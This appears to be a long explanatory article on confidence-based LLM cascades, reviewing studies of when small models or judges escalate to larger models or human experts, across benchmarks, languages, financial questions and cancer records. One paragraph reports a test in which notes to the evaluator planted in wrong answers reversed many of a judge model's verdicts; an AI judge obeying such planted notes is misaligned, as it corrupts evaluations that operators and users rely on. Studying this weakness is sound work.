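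Escalating only when unsure saves little if the first judge is weak. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compares a newer version of JEV with Kev-4B, a small open model of the same type, using Claude Opus 5.5 as the large model. The test sets include LLMBar, which checks whether answers follow instructions, and RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers.

| First judge | Test set | Alone | Escalated | Cascade | Opus 5.5 alone |
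| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kev-4B | JudgeBench | 65.3% | 67% | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| Kev-4B | LLMBar | 78.2% | 80% | 91.0% | 91.7% |
| Kev-4B | RewardBench 2 | 68.5% | 16% | 73.4% | 90.5% |
| JEV 1.14 | JudgeBench | 81.5% | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| JEV 1.14 | LLMBar | 87.5% | 10% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| JEV 1.14 | RewardBench 2 | 82.0% | 0% | 82.0% | 90.5% |

Kev-4B escalated most pairs on JudgeBench and LLMBar, partly because its verdict often depended on which text came first. Swapping the two texts changed its choice on 38.6% of JudgeBench pairs, and the cascade automatically escalated all of these.

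The failures on RewardBench 2 came instead from how the thresholds were chosen. Subramanian set each threshold to the lowest value that kept the cascade within a point of Opus on a small development set, with no safety margin. For RewardBench 2, that set had 78 questions, which happened to be easier than the test questions. On the test questions, the cascade with Kev-4B fell 17 points short of Opus, and JEV escalated nothing.

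### Text that misleads a confident judge

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the error rate among the verdicts a judge keeps depends on the material. At a threshold of 0.9, JEV was wrong on 1.8% of the verdicts it kept on RewardBench and 5.7% on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues also tested it on RM-Bench, which presents the same content in plainer or more elaborate styles. JEV was wrong on 1.5% of the verdicts it kept when the better answer was more elaborate, and on 7.9% when the worse answer was. In the latter case, the cascade scored a point below GPT-6. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have closed the gap but escalated 76% of the pairs. On general prose with no reference text to check against, JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.498, about the same as chance, so no threshold could help.

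A text can also contain a message to the judge. Subramanian tested this by inserting a note to the evaluator in the wrong answer of each pair. The notes reversed 23.3% of JEV's correct verdicts, compared with 49% for another model, Mercury-Decide, and none for a third, DReX-Max. An operator who calibrated a judge only on ordinary text would not detect this weakness.

Escalation also doesn't correct errors that both models make. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. But JEV was completely certain on 2,332 items across the study's main tests, and on all but two of these, JEV and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong, so sending them all to GPT-6 would have changed almost nothing. JEV was wrong on about 50 of them by the benchmarks' labels, though some of the labels are mistaken. Rao and Callison-Burch had already found, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026),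 that three low-priced language models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, so a cascade of such judges saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single judge. Li and colleagues did not test adding a final human review.

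## Confident errors in four languages, financial reports and cancer records

The limits of the JEV and GPT-6 cascade apply to cascades in general. Escalation corrects a small model's mistake only if the model's confidence score is below the threshold and the next stage is right.

| Small model | Score | Next stage | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Low | Right | Corrected error |
| Wrong | High | Not asked | Accepted error |
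| Wrong | Low | Wrong | Second answer paid for, still wrong |
| Right | Low | Right | Second answer paid for, no benefit |
| Right | Low | Wrong | New error |

A higher threshold catches more of the confident errors, but if both models make the same error, the operator needs a better next stage.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rescue Routing*, counted these outcomes for two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions. The larger model corrected the smaller one on 12.4% of the questions and was wrong where the smaller one was right on 5.3%. The 7.1-point difference is the larger model's lead in accuracy (68.9% against 61.8%). On the other 82.3% of questions, escalation could not change whether the answer was right.

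A score that finds the small model's errors well may be worse at finding the ones a larger model would correct. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, had a small model answer each school maths problem ten times and used disagreement among the answers as the score. Its AUROC was 0.871 for finding the small model's errors but 0.734 for finding those the large model would correct. In a small preliminary test on questions about obscure people and things, both models were wrong 72% of the time. Escalating those questions would not have corrected the errors, so the operator would have needed to look up the answers.

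Escalation sometimes works as intended. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compares models with human markers in educational assessment using kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The small GPT model scored 0.87 on the decisions it kept and 0.50 on those it escalated, so its confidence separated easy cases from hard ones. The large GPT model raised agreement on the escalated decisions by 0.17, to about 0.67, which is still well below the small model's score on the decisions it kept.

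### When a confidence threshold is the best rule

A confidence score describes one model, but the benefit of escalating depends on two. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when a threshold on the first model's confidence is still the best possible rule. Let p₁(x) be the probability that the small model answers query x correctly, and p₂(x) the same for the large model. The best rule is

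escalate if p₂(x) − p₁(x) > c

where c is the gain in accuracy that would justify paying for the large model. A confidence threshold t uses only the small model:

escalate if p₁(x) < t

The two rules perform equally well at every budget if ranking the queries by p₁ gives the same order as ranking them by p₁ − p₂. This is true when the large model is equally likely to be right on every query, for example because it is always right. It is also true if the large model is less accurate on the same queries as the small model, as long as its accuracy falls more slowly.

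The condition fails if, for example, both models have a 30% chance of answering query A correctly, and on query B the small model has a 60% chance and the large model 95%. A confidence threshold escalates A first, which gains nothing, while escalating B would raise the chance of a correct answer by 35 percentage points.

Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated this with image classifiers. The first model recognised all kinds of objects, and the second had learned mostly from pictures of dogs. A confidence threshold sent the second model difficult pictures of things other than dogs, on which it did worse than the first. Thresholds also did poorly when the mix of classes changed between training and testing, and when some training labels were random, because both models were then guessing on the affected classes. In all three settings, a small network that predicted the difference between the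 two models usually chose between them better than the threshold did. But it needed training examples with known answers, and in one test it overfitted them badly.

The condition is also about the true probability that the small model is right, which a real score only estimates. A cascade can accept confident errors even when the condition holds.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, puts the same idea in terms of AUROC. For a cascade of two models, the gain in accuracy over escalating the same number of queries at random, averaged over all escalation rates, is

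average gain = g(small) − g(large)

g(m) = a_m (1 − a_m) (AUROC_m − ½)

Here a_m is the accuracy of model m, and AUROC_m is the chance that the small model's score is higher on a query that m answers correctly than on one that m gets wrong. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the large one is right 80% of the time, and the score has an AUROC of 0.9 for the small model's answers. If its AUROC for the large model's answers is 0.6, the average gain is 0.096 − 0.016 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. If the large model's AUROC is also 0.9, the gain falls to 3.2 points. The score finds the small model's errors equally well in both cases, but in the second it mostly identifies questions that are hard for both models.

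Bouchard simulated such scores for eight language models, keeping the AUROC for the current model's answers at 0.9. As the scores came to reflect shared difficulty, the gain over random escalation fell from 4.5 to 1.4 points on MMLU and from 3.9 to −1.1 points on a set of maths problems, where choosing at random would have been better. Pishehvar and colleagues found a real score of this kind on artificial arithmetic problems. Disagreement among ten answers predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87, but a formula that counted the digits and operations in the question did about as well.

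Confidence is still useful. With real confidence scores, Bouchard's two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing a third model usually added nothing.

### One threshold for four languages

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence-based escalation in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. It paired a small and a large model from each of three families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2). All six models have 1 to 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The multiple-choice tasks were answering questions about a passage (Belebele), identifying the topic of a text (SIB-200) and answering academic questions (MMLU-ProX-Lite). The confidence score was the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices.

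The paper's accuracy figures are enough to work out how often each outcome occurred. For the Qwen3 pair, averaged over the four languages:

| Task | Both right | Only large model right | Only small model right | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a passage | 43.8% | 30.7% | 4.9% | 20.6% |
| Topic of a text | 71.7% | 12.6% | 3.6% | 12.1% |
| Academic questions | 13.9% | 15.4% | 6.9% | 63.8% |

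On the academic questions, the large model corrected 15.4% of the small model's answers. But for every two answers it corrected, it got nearly one wrong that the small model had right.

Hossen and colleagues then measured how well low confidence predicted which answers the large model would correct. The table averages their AUROC figures over the three families.

| Language | Questions about a passage | Topic of a text | Academic questions |
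| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Bangla | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Hindi | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Urdu | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

Confidence was a better guide in English than in the other three languages, except on the academic questions, where it was useless in all four. When the researchers escalated half of the queries, selecting them by confidence beat selecting them at random by 1.4 to 4.7 points on the passages and 2.5 to 5.6 points on the topics. On the academic questions, only the Llama pair gained, by 1.1 points.

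The models seem to have failed on the academic questions for different reasons. The small Llama model was right on 13.8% of the fifth of questions where it was most confident, slightly less than its 14.8% overall, so its confidence was almost no guide to its accuracy. The small Qwen3 model's confidence was informative, since it was right on 36.5% of its most confident fifth and 20.8% overall. Yet using confidence to choose which questions to escalate was no better than chance. Bouchard's formula may explain this. When both models are right less than half the time, a(1 − a), where a is a model's accuracy, is larger for the more accurate model, here 0.21 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. A score that tracked both models' accuracy equally well would then do worse than random escalation.

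Queries in all four languages were ranked together, which amounts to using a single threshold, so the languages got unequal shares of the escalations to the large model. The next table averages the results over all tasks and families, with half of the queries escalated. The last column shows what the accuracy would have been with equal shares.

| Language | Share escalated | Accuracy | Accuracy with equal shares |
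| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

Hossen and colleagues conclude that English speakers are the most clearly disadvantaged. But English loses only 1.4 points and still finishes at least nine points ahead of every other language. The single threshold shifted some help towards people whom the small models served worse, but not reliably. Bangla got the smallest share of help in three of the nine combinations of task and model family. The imbalance could also be much larger than the averages. With Qwen3 on the passages, the cascade escalated 28% of the English questions and 59% of the Hindi ones.

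Escalating the same share of queries in each language would not make accuracy equal, and neither would escalating every query. On the passages, the large Qwen3 model was right 88% of the time in English but only 69% to 70% in the other languages. A Bangla speaker is more likely than an English speaker to get a wrong answer from the small model, and less likely to get a right one after escalation. The small model is also less likely to show low confidence in Bangla on the errors that escalation could fix.

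The savings were also smaller than expected from the escalation rates, because the Qwen3 and Llama models tended to have low confidence on long texts, which take longer to process. Escalating half the queries saved 3% of the running time for Qwen3 and 1% for Llama, compared with using the large model for everything. The Gemma pair saved 32%, but its large model had to run at a slower setting.

### Financial answers that are wrong every time

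A common test of a model's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly and check whether its answers agree. Yue and colleagues built their cascade on this test, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang of *Signed Rescue Routing*) measured how common such mistakes are in FinQA, a set of questions that financial analysts wrote about company filings. Each answer is a number, such as a growth rate, that the model has to calculate from the filing.

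Wang had three models each answer about 6,100 questions, then sampled eight more answers to each question. The first answer counted as confident if all eight matched it.

| Model | Wrong answers | Confident and wrong | Share of errors that were confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 19% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 14% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 5% | 13% |

A cascade that accepted only answers with complete agreement would still accept 62% of Qwen3's errors. Llama makes more errors than the other two models, but the same check would catch most of them because Llama's answers reach complete agreement much less often. But it would also escalate about 65% of Llama's answers, compared with 17% of Qwen3's. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found large differences among eight models in when they escalate, even within the same family. An operator who replaces a model therefore has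 to test the escalation rule again, even if the new model is more accurate.

In the largest group of confident errors, the model had found the right figures in the filing and then calculated the wrong thing. A reviewer who checked only that the figures came from the filing would miss these errors.

Wang then asked how many errors people would see if they could review only 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers, and ranked the answers in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate. Wang showed the model its answer in a second prompt, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the score. The second used a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers the model computes internally while writing the answer. Wang trained the probe on answers already marked right or wrong. In the table, the figure before each slash is for the model's own estimate and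 the figure after it is for the probe.

| Model | Errors found, 10% reviewed | 20% reviewed | 30% reviewed | Confident errors found, 20% reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% / 27% | 37% / 45% | 50% / 58% | 23% / 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18% / 26% | 32% / 44% | 44% / 58% | 22% / 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% / 22% | 36% / 38% | 48% / 51% | 7% / 26% |

With 20% of answers reviewed, the probe found 7.5 points more of Qwen3's errors and 12.0 points more of Gemma's. For Llama, it was no better than combining the model's own estimate with its word probabilities.

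The most worrying results are in the last column. Reviewing 20% of the answers at random would find about 20% of the confident errors. Choosing the answers by Llama's own estimate is a reasonable way to find many errors, but it found 7% of the confident ones, because reviewers spent their time on answers for which the model showed low confidence.

The probe helps reviewers catch more errors, but many would remain. Qwen3 gets 30% of the answers wrong, so with a perfect ranking, reviewers who checked 30% of the answers would see nearly every error. The probe found 58% of the errors. If reviewers checked 20% of the answers and corrected every error they saw, about 17% of all answers would still be wrong, compared with 19% using the model's own estimate.

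It is also unclear how far the probe detects mistakes in a particular answer. A version that read the model's state before the model began its answer did nearly as well on confident answers, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73 compared with the original probe's 0.70 to 0.77. Like a router, this version can only learn which questions the model tends to get wrong. In a pilot, a probe trained on a network with random weights, which contains no knowledge of finance, still reached about 0.63 by picking up surface features of the text.

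The probe did not transfer well either. When Wang trained it on FinQA and tested it on another set of financial questions, or the reverse, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it usually did worse than the model's own outputs. It also needs access to the model's internals, so anyone using a commercial model through an API can't use it.

### Choosing which cancer records to review

An operator without that access can still use the reviewers' past decisions. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb did this in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (2026), using the treatment histories of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Doctors number the successive stages of cancer treatment as "lines of therapy", and researchers use the numbers to decide which patients belong in a study. GPT-5-mini read each history and decided whether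 each change of treatment began a new line. It disagreed with clinicians on 56 of 780 changes, or 7%. The histories came from an earlier study, so a mistake would have distorted research results but not affected anyone's treatment.

GPT-5-mini also rated its confidence in each decision from 0 to 10, and 96% of the ratings were 8 or higher. To rank patients, Oni and colleagues multiplied the ratings across each history. If every rating is 9 out of 10, a patient with three changes of treatment scores 0.73 and a patient with ten changes scores 0.35. The ranking therefore mostly measured how long each history was.

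The errors depended far more on the type of change. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of the changes but only 5% of the errors. Stem-cell transplants were involved in 9% of the changes and 34% of the errors. A transplant may complete the current treatment or respond to a relapse, and the record often doesn't show which. Clinicians settled such cases using context that was missing from the record. A larger model reading the same record would also lack that context, which is a good reason to escalate these cases to a person.

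Oni and colleagues' alternative score counts how often clinicians have reversed the model on similar decisions. The estimated chance that a decision is wrong is

(e + 4π) / (n + 4)

where clinicians have checked n decisions of this kind and reversed e of them. The starting estimate π comes from how consistently clinicians treat that type of change, and it counts as much as four checked cases. If π is 0.2 and clinicians have reversed 3 of 10 decisions, the estimate is 3.8/14, or 27%. The patient's score is the estimated chance that every decision in the history is right, and clinicians review the lowest-scoring patients first. Each batch of reviews updates the estimates.

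The researchers simulated this process on 100 random groups of 100 patients. They counted how many histories clinicians would have to review before no more than 5% of the group had an uncorrected error.

| Order of review | Patients reviewed to reach 5% | Unreviewed histories fully correct, after 42% reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 81.9% | 71.0% |
| Model's own confidence | 62.2% | 83.3% |
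| Clinicians' past decisions | 44.6% | 90.9% |
| Perfect ranking | 29.8% | 100% |

Ordering reviews by the model's own confidence helped, but it took twice as many reviews as a perfect ranking. Using clinicians' past decisions removed more than half of those extra reviews. All four methods fed the clinicians' corrections back to GPT-5-mini in the same way, so the differences come from the order of review.

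The 5% is a share of all patients, but the errors are all among patients whom nobody reviewed. So when clinicians have reviewed 44.6% of the patients, about 9% of the remaining histories contain a mistake.

In practice, an operator can't see the remaining errors and has to decide when to stop from an estimate. The estimate from the score based on past decisions was cautious. It typically fell to 5% after clinicians had reviewed 56% of the patients, when the true figure was 2.1%. The estimate from the model's own confidence didn't fall to 5% until they had reviewed 84%. The simulation treats the clinicians' original decisions as correct, so it leaves out reviewers' mistakes, which would matter most in the disputed cases that this method sends them first.

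## A cascade that ends with a human expert

In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, clinicians checked the work of a single model. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) combines a small model, a large model and a human expert in one cascade, with one rule for calling the large model and another for calling the expert. The figures below come from this version, which they presented at a workshop in 2025. They presented the final version, *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, at NeurIPS that December.

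The experiments used no human participants. They used each test set's answer key in place of the expert, so the expert answers were always correct and immediately available.

### Confidence calls the large model, uncertainty calls the expert

A question passes through the system in these steps:

1. The small model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A model reads the question and the answer and replies "yes" or "no" to whether the answer is correct. The raw score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Either the small or the large model can do this check.
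3. A statistical model, fitted to 100 answers already marked right or wrong, turns the raw score into two numbers, a confidence score and an uncertainty.
4. If the uncertainty is above its threshold, the question goes to the expert. Otherwise the system returns the small model's answer if confidence is above a second threshold, and calls the large model if it is not.
5. The large model's answer gets an uncertainty in the same way. If that is above a third threshold, the expert answers. If not, the user gets the large model's answer.

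The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the confidence score, or roughly how far off that estimate might be. If 50 of 100 earlier answers with similar scores were right, the estimate is 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which is the initial value Fanconi and van der Schaar use for both uncertainty thresholds. If 500 of 1,000 were right, the estimate is still 50%, but the standard deviation is only 1.6 points. The larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but the answer is still equally likely to be right or wrong.

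This matters most at the last step, because the large model's answer doesn't have to meet a confidence threshold. An answer with an estimated 30% chance of being right, give or take 4 points, goes to the user because the uncertainty is below 5 points. It would go to a human expert only if the estimate were less precise.

The confidence and the uncertainty also both come from the same raw score. Two answers with the same raw score from the same checker get the same confidence and uncertainty, however different the questions are. So the uncertainty can't flag an unfamiliar kind of question unless the raw score is unusual too.

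The descriptions of the system differ on what happens when the small model's answer has high uncertainty. In the workshop paper's equations, the question goes straight to the expert, as in step 4, but in a figure caption it goes to the large model first. In Fanconi and van der Schaar's poster for the final version, such a question goes to the expert if the small model's confidence is high and to the large model if that confidence is low.

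### What a penalty of 0.1 implies

To choose the three thresholds, the system tries to minimise a single number, the risk:

risk = P(a model answers and is wrong) + λ_c × average computing cost + λ_a × P(the expert is called)

A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. The weights λ_c and λ_a set the penalties for computing and for calls to the expert relative to that. The experiments used λ_c = 0.00001 and λ_a = 0.1, so ten calls to the expert add the same penalty as one wrong answer. Once a model has answered, its computing penalty is fixed, so calling the expert minimizes the expected penalty whenever the answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

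The thresholds can't reliably implement that rule because they trigger a call to the expert based on uncertainty. If the large model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, and that estimate is precise, returning the answer adds 0.4 to the risk and calling the expert adds 0.1. The expert still isn't called, because the uncertainty in the estimate is low.

The formula has no term for the expert's own mistakes. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, describes abstention as a special case of deferring to an expert. Here it is the case where the expert costs the same on every question. A real reviewer's penalty would be

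reviewer's error rate + (reviewer's fee ÷ cost of an error)

In the imaginary service described earlier, reviewers charged $2 per case and got six of their 60 cases wrong. Their errors alone account for the whole 0.1 penalty, and if an error costs $20, their fee adds another 0.1. Their error rate also depends on which cases they receive, and a cascade sends them the hard ones. The penalty also stays the same when cases pile up.

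Computing looks expensive next to this expert. Fanconi and van der Schaar calculate the cost of an answer as

cost = billions of parameters × (input tokens + 5 × output tokens)

For a 150-token question and a 250-token answer, the formula gives a model with 8 billion parameters a cost of 8 × 1,400, or 11,200 units, which adds 0.112 to the risk after weighting. If the experiments used the formula as printed, they treated an infallible expert as cheaper than a paragraph or two from this model, which is very small for a "large" model. At GPT-6 Luna's price, 250 output tokens cost about a hundredth of a cent.

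An operator could set more realistic weights, and *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) proposes deriving them from dollar prices for errors, delay and abstentions. Another option is to replace the penalty with a fixed requirement. Hou, Park and colleagues do this in a telecommunications cascade that also ends with human experts. It minimises the average processing cost while guaranteeing a minimum level of alignment for the automated answers.

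### An equation that charges 1.1 for the expert

The workshop paper later expands the risk into a form that a computer can minimise. There the first term, the chance of a wrong answer, becomes

1 − E[Correct]

where E[Correct] is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. But one minus this share includes every question that went to the expert, as well as the wrong answers. A call to the expert therefore costs 1 for not being a correct answer from a model, plus the penalty of 0.1.

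The difference reverses the decision. For an answer with a 40% chance of being right:

| Formula | Return the answer | Call the expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk as first defined | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Risk as expanded | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Under the expanded formula, even an answer certain to be wrong carries a penalty of only 1, so the best policy is never to call the expert. Subtracting the share of questions sent to the expert would correct the formula. The paper's appendix has the same flaw in its formula for the single-model baselines. This may be a write-up error, and the poster by Fanconi and van der Schaar gives only the original definition. But if the code followed the expanded formula, the system was learning to avoid the expert.

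The system adjusts its thresholds as it runs. Each time the expert answers a question, the system adds the question and answer to a set of examples. After every batch of ten, it calculates how a small change in each threshold would affect the risk on those examples, and shifts each threshold in the direction that lowers it. A tiny shift in a strict threshold usually changes no decisions, so it doesn't show which direction lowers the risk. Fanconi and van der Schaar therefore replace each yes-or-no decision with a smooth curve while tuning the thresholds.

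The expanded formula uses the confidence score as the chance that a model is right, and does not include the expert's answer. The expert's answers can affect the thresholds only if the system uses them to recalibrate its confidence scores.

Even then, feedback comes only from questions that reached the expert, so the system can't learn from the wrong answers it accepts. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in a simpler setting, where a classifier can either call a costly expert or guess and get no feedback. Spot checks on accepted answers would supply the missing feedback but would take more of the expert's time.

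### Science questions and medical exams

The first experiment tested only the step from the small model to the large one. Fanconi and van der Schaar used Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions: easy and harder school science, a US medical licensing exam (MedQA) and Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA). They didn't use a threshold here. The cascade escalated at random, with a probability that depended on the confidence score. (The paper gives that probability as the confidence score itself, which would escalate the most trusted answers most often. Presumably it was one minus the score.)

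They measured how much accuracy each extra unit of cost bought. For the cascade, this is

(cascade's accuracy − small model's accuracy) ÷ (cascade's cost − small model's cost)

and they compared it with the same ratio for using the large model on every question. A result of zero means that the cascade did no better, for its cost, than sending a random share of the questions to the large model without any check. The table shows the results when the large model checked the small one's answers, with standard errors.

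| Small and large model | Easy science | Harder science | US medical exam | Indian medical exams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B and 8B | +118% ± 16 | +38% ± 14 | +5.6% ± 9.7 | −3.7% ± 9.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B and 7B | +243% ± 36 | +89% ± 26 | +1.7% ± 16.3 | −10.0% ± 10.1 |
| Llama 3B and 8B | +77% ± 112 | −0.7% ± 84 | −34% ± 46 | −39% ± 20 |
| Qwen 3B and 7B | +314% ± 136 | +99% ± 76 | −24% ± 17 | −17% ± 17 |

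On easy science questions, the first cascade got more than twice as much accuracy for each extra unit of cost. The confidence score was least useful on the medical exams, where a mistake in practice could hurt someone. None of the four cascades showed a gain there distinguishable from noise, and six of the eight results were negative. The appendix gives −6.6% instead of +5.6% for the first cascade on the US exam, which would make seven negative results, but both figures are within the margin of error.

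Most of the difference on the science questions came from the choice of checker. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama checked its own answers in the same way, all four results were slightly negative.

A large model can check an answer more cheaply than it can write one, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. With the lengths used above, the large model reads 400 tokens and writes one word to check an answer, which costs 3,240 units, compared with 11,200 for writing a full answer. The small model's answer costs 1,400, so the first stage costs about 41% as much as an answer from the large model, and most of that is the check. By the rule given earlier, the first stage saves money only if it settles more than 41% of the questions, even though the small model alone costs an eighth as much as the large one.

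The second experiment added the expert. The cascade worked through 1,000 questions from each set, adjusting its thresholds along the way, and was compared with each Llama model on its own, which could also call the expert. The cascade accumulated less risk than either model on both science sets and on the Indian exams, but its advantage on the US exam was unclear. Fanconi and van der Schaar suggest that poor confidence estimates were the reason. They report the running total of risk, but not how many wrong answers reached the user or how many questions went to the expert. A lower total is hard to interpret because the two versions of the formula penalize calls to the expert so differently.

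The final version adds MMLU to the test sets, and according to its abstract, the framework still beats single models "in most cases". The van der Schaar Lab (2025) omits that qualification in its own summary, which says the framework improved accuracy and efficiency on general and medical benchmarks. In the workshop version, the main support for the claim about medical benchmarks is the running total on the Indian exams.

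### Letting the small model hand over directly

If a question will go to a person anyway, skipping the large model saves money. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, tested this idea with a simpler rule than the one above. The small model has two confidence thresholds. The cascade returns the small model's answer if its confidence is above the higher threshold, passes the question to the large model if it is between the two, and abstains immediately if it is below the lower one. The large model has a single confidence threshold, below which the cascade also abstains.

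The paper illustrates the saving with a large model that abstains on 30% of queries. Suppose the small model's score correctly flags a fifth of those, or 6% of all queries, and wrongly flags another 1.5% that the large model would have answered. The cascade then stops 7.5% of queries at the small model, and the abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%. If a query stopped there costs a tenth as much, the total bill falls by 6.75%.

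In this example, the large model would also have made 80% of the early handovers. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the price of a human review. At the imaginary service's prices, 100 early handovers save $2 in calls to the large model, but the 20 false alarms among them cost $40 in extra reviews. The operator breaks even only if the large model would also have made 99 of the 100 handovers. This calculation ignores any mistakes the large model would have made on the false alarms.

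The small model's score therefore has to separate questions that are too hard only for the small model from questions that are too hard for both models, which is harder than predicting the small model's own errors. Bouchard showed that a score is a poor guide to escalation if it mostly reflects difficulty that the two models share, but early abstention requires the score to detect that shared difficulty.

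How well a small model can predict a large model's confidence depends on the small model. Zellinger's later thesis, *White Elephants and Cash Cows*, compares the confidence of smaller Llama models with that of the 405-billion-parameter version on MMLU. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) rises from 0.21 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.57 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Ignoring ties, this means the smallest model orders two random questions by confidence the same way as the largest about 60% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter model does so about 78% of the time. Zellinger and colleagues found that smaller models could often predict some of the large model's abstentions with high precision. But for the largest Llama they combined the scores of all four smaller models, so this result doesn't show what the smallest could do alone.

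The main experiment used 16 two-model cascades built from Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o models. The thresholds were tuned on about 300 examples per benchmark and tested on about 1,000. The loss has the same form as Fanconi and van der Schaar's original risk, and the results were averaged over a range of weights for cost and abstention. The table compares cascades in which either model can abstain with cascades in which only the large one can.

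| Benchmark | Errors | Computing cost | Abstention rate | Overall loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths (GSM8K) | −6.8% | −4.1% | +3.7 points | −1.2% |
| Indian medical exams (MedMCQA) | −1.6% | −11.1% | +2.2 points | −1.9% |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | −3.2% | −15.2% | +3.0 points | −3.2% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −1.4% | −7.5% | +2.0 points | +2.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −2.4% | −19.7% | +2.5 points | −1.7% |
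| News summaries (XSum) | −14.6% | −20.3% | +11.0 points | −7.3% |
| Average | −5.0% | −13.0% | +4.1 points | −2.2% |

The changes in error and cost are relative, while the change in abstention rate is in percentage points. In absolute terms, the average error rate fell from 13.7% to 13.0%. Per 1,000 queries, that is seven fewer wrong answers and 41 more abstentions. If the error rate is a share of all queries, as it is in the loss, the other 34 abstentions are on queries that the cascade would otherwise have answered correctly. The operator would send human reviewers about six more cases for every error avoided. If the reviewers were wrong on one case in ten, they would make about four errors on the 41 extra cases, cancelling more than half of the benefit.

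The averages include settings where the penalty for abstaining is very low. For the cascade from the smallest Llama to the largest, the benefits were concentrated where computing cost mattered a good deal and the penalty for abstaining was low to moderate. Operators with expensive reviewers can expect smaller benefits. The summaries also strongly affect the average. Without them, errors fell by about 3% and abstentions rose by 2.7 points.

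Early abstention increased the loss on the trivia questions, by 16.9% for the pair of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. This should never happen if the thresholds are right, because the operator can recover the ordinary cascade by setting the small model's lower threshold to zero. With only 300 examples to tune on, the extra threshold was sometimes set wrongly.

On the medical questions, early abstention mostly saved computing. The cascades gave users wrong answers to 19.4% of all queries with early abstention and 19.7% without it. These averages include settings that discourage abstention, and an operator could choose settings that make the cascade abstain more often.

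## Content moderation and the price of an error

Fanconi and van der Schaar gave one wrong answer the same cost as ten calls to an expert, but they didn't take that ratio from any real service. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, estimated both prices for content moderation, which means deciding whether a post or video breaks a set of rules. In their system, a language model makes the decision and a second, much simpler model predicts the chance that the decision is right. If that chance is too low, a human reviewer decides instead. Seven of the nine authors work for Zefr, a company that screens online videos for advertisers, so they have access to real business costs but also a commercial interest in the result.

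### Predicting when the model is wrong

The language model answers with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, and 3 if the rules don't settle the case. The API also returns the probability of each digit. Suppose the model gives "yes" 70%, "no" 20% and "inconclusive evidence" 10%. Three simple signals follow from these numbers. The highest probability is 0.7, the margin between the top two is 0.5, and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread, is 1.16 bits. (It would be 0 if one answer had all the probability and 2 if all four were equally likely.)

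The second model, or predictor, combines these signals with the confidence the language model states in words and numbers, and with the two "inconclusive" answers. It is a ridge regression, which adds up the signals using learned weights that are kept small, and a further step turns the sum into a probability. Bachar and colleagues trained it on about 3,500 text decisions or 800 video decisions with known answers. They tried prompting the language model to reason step by step, but left those results out because this raised its confidence and worsened its calibration.

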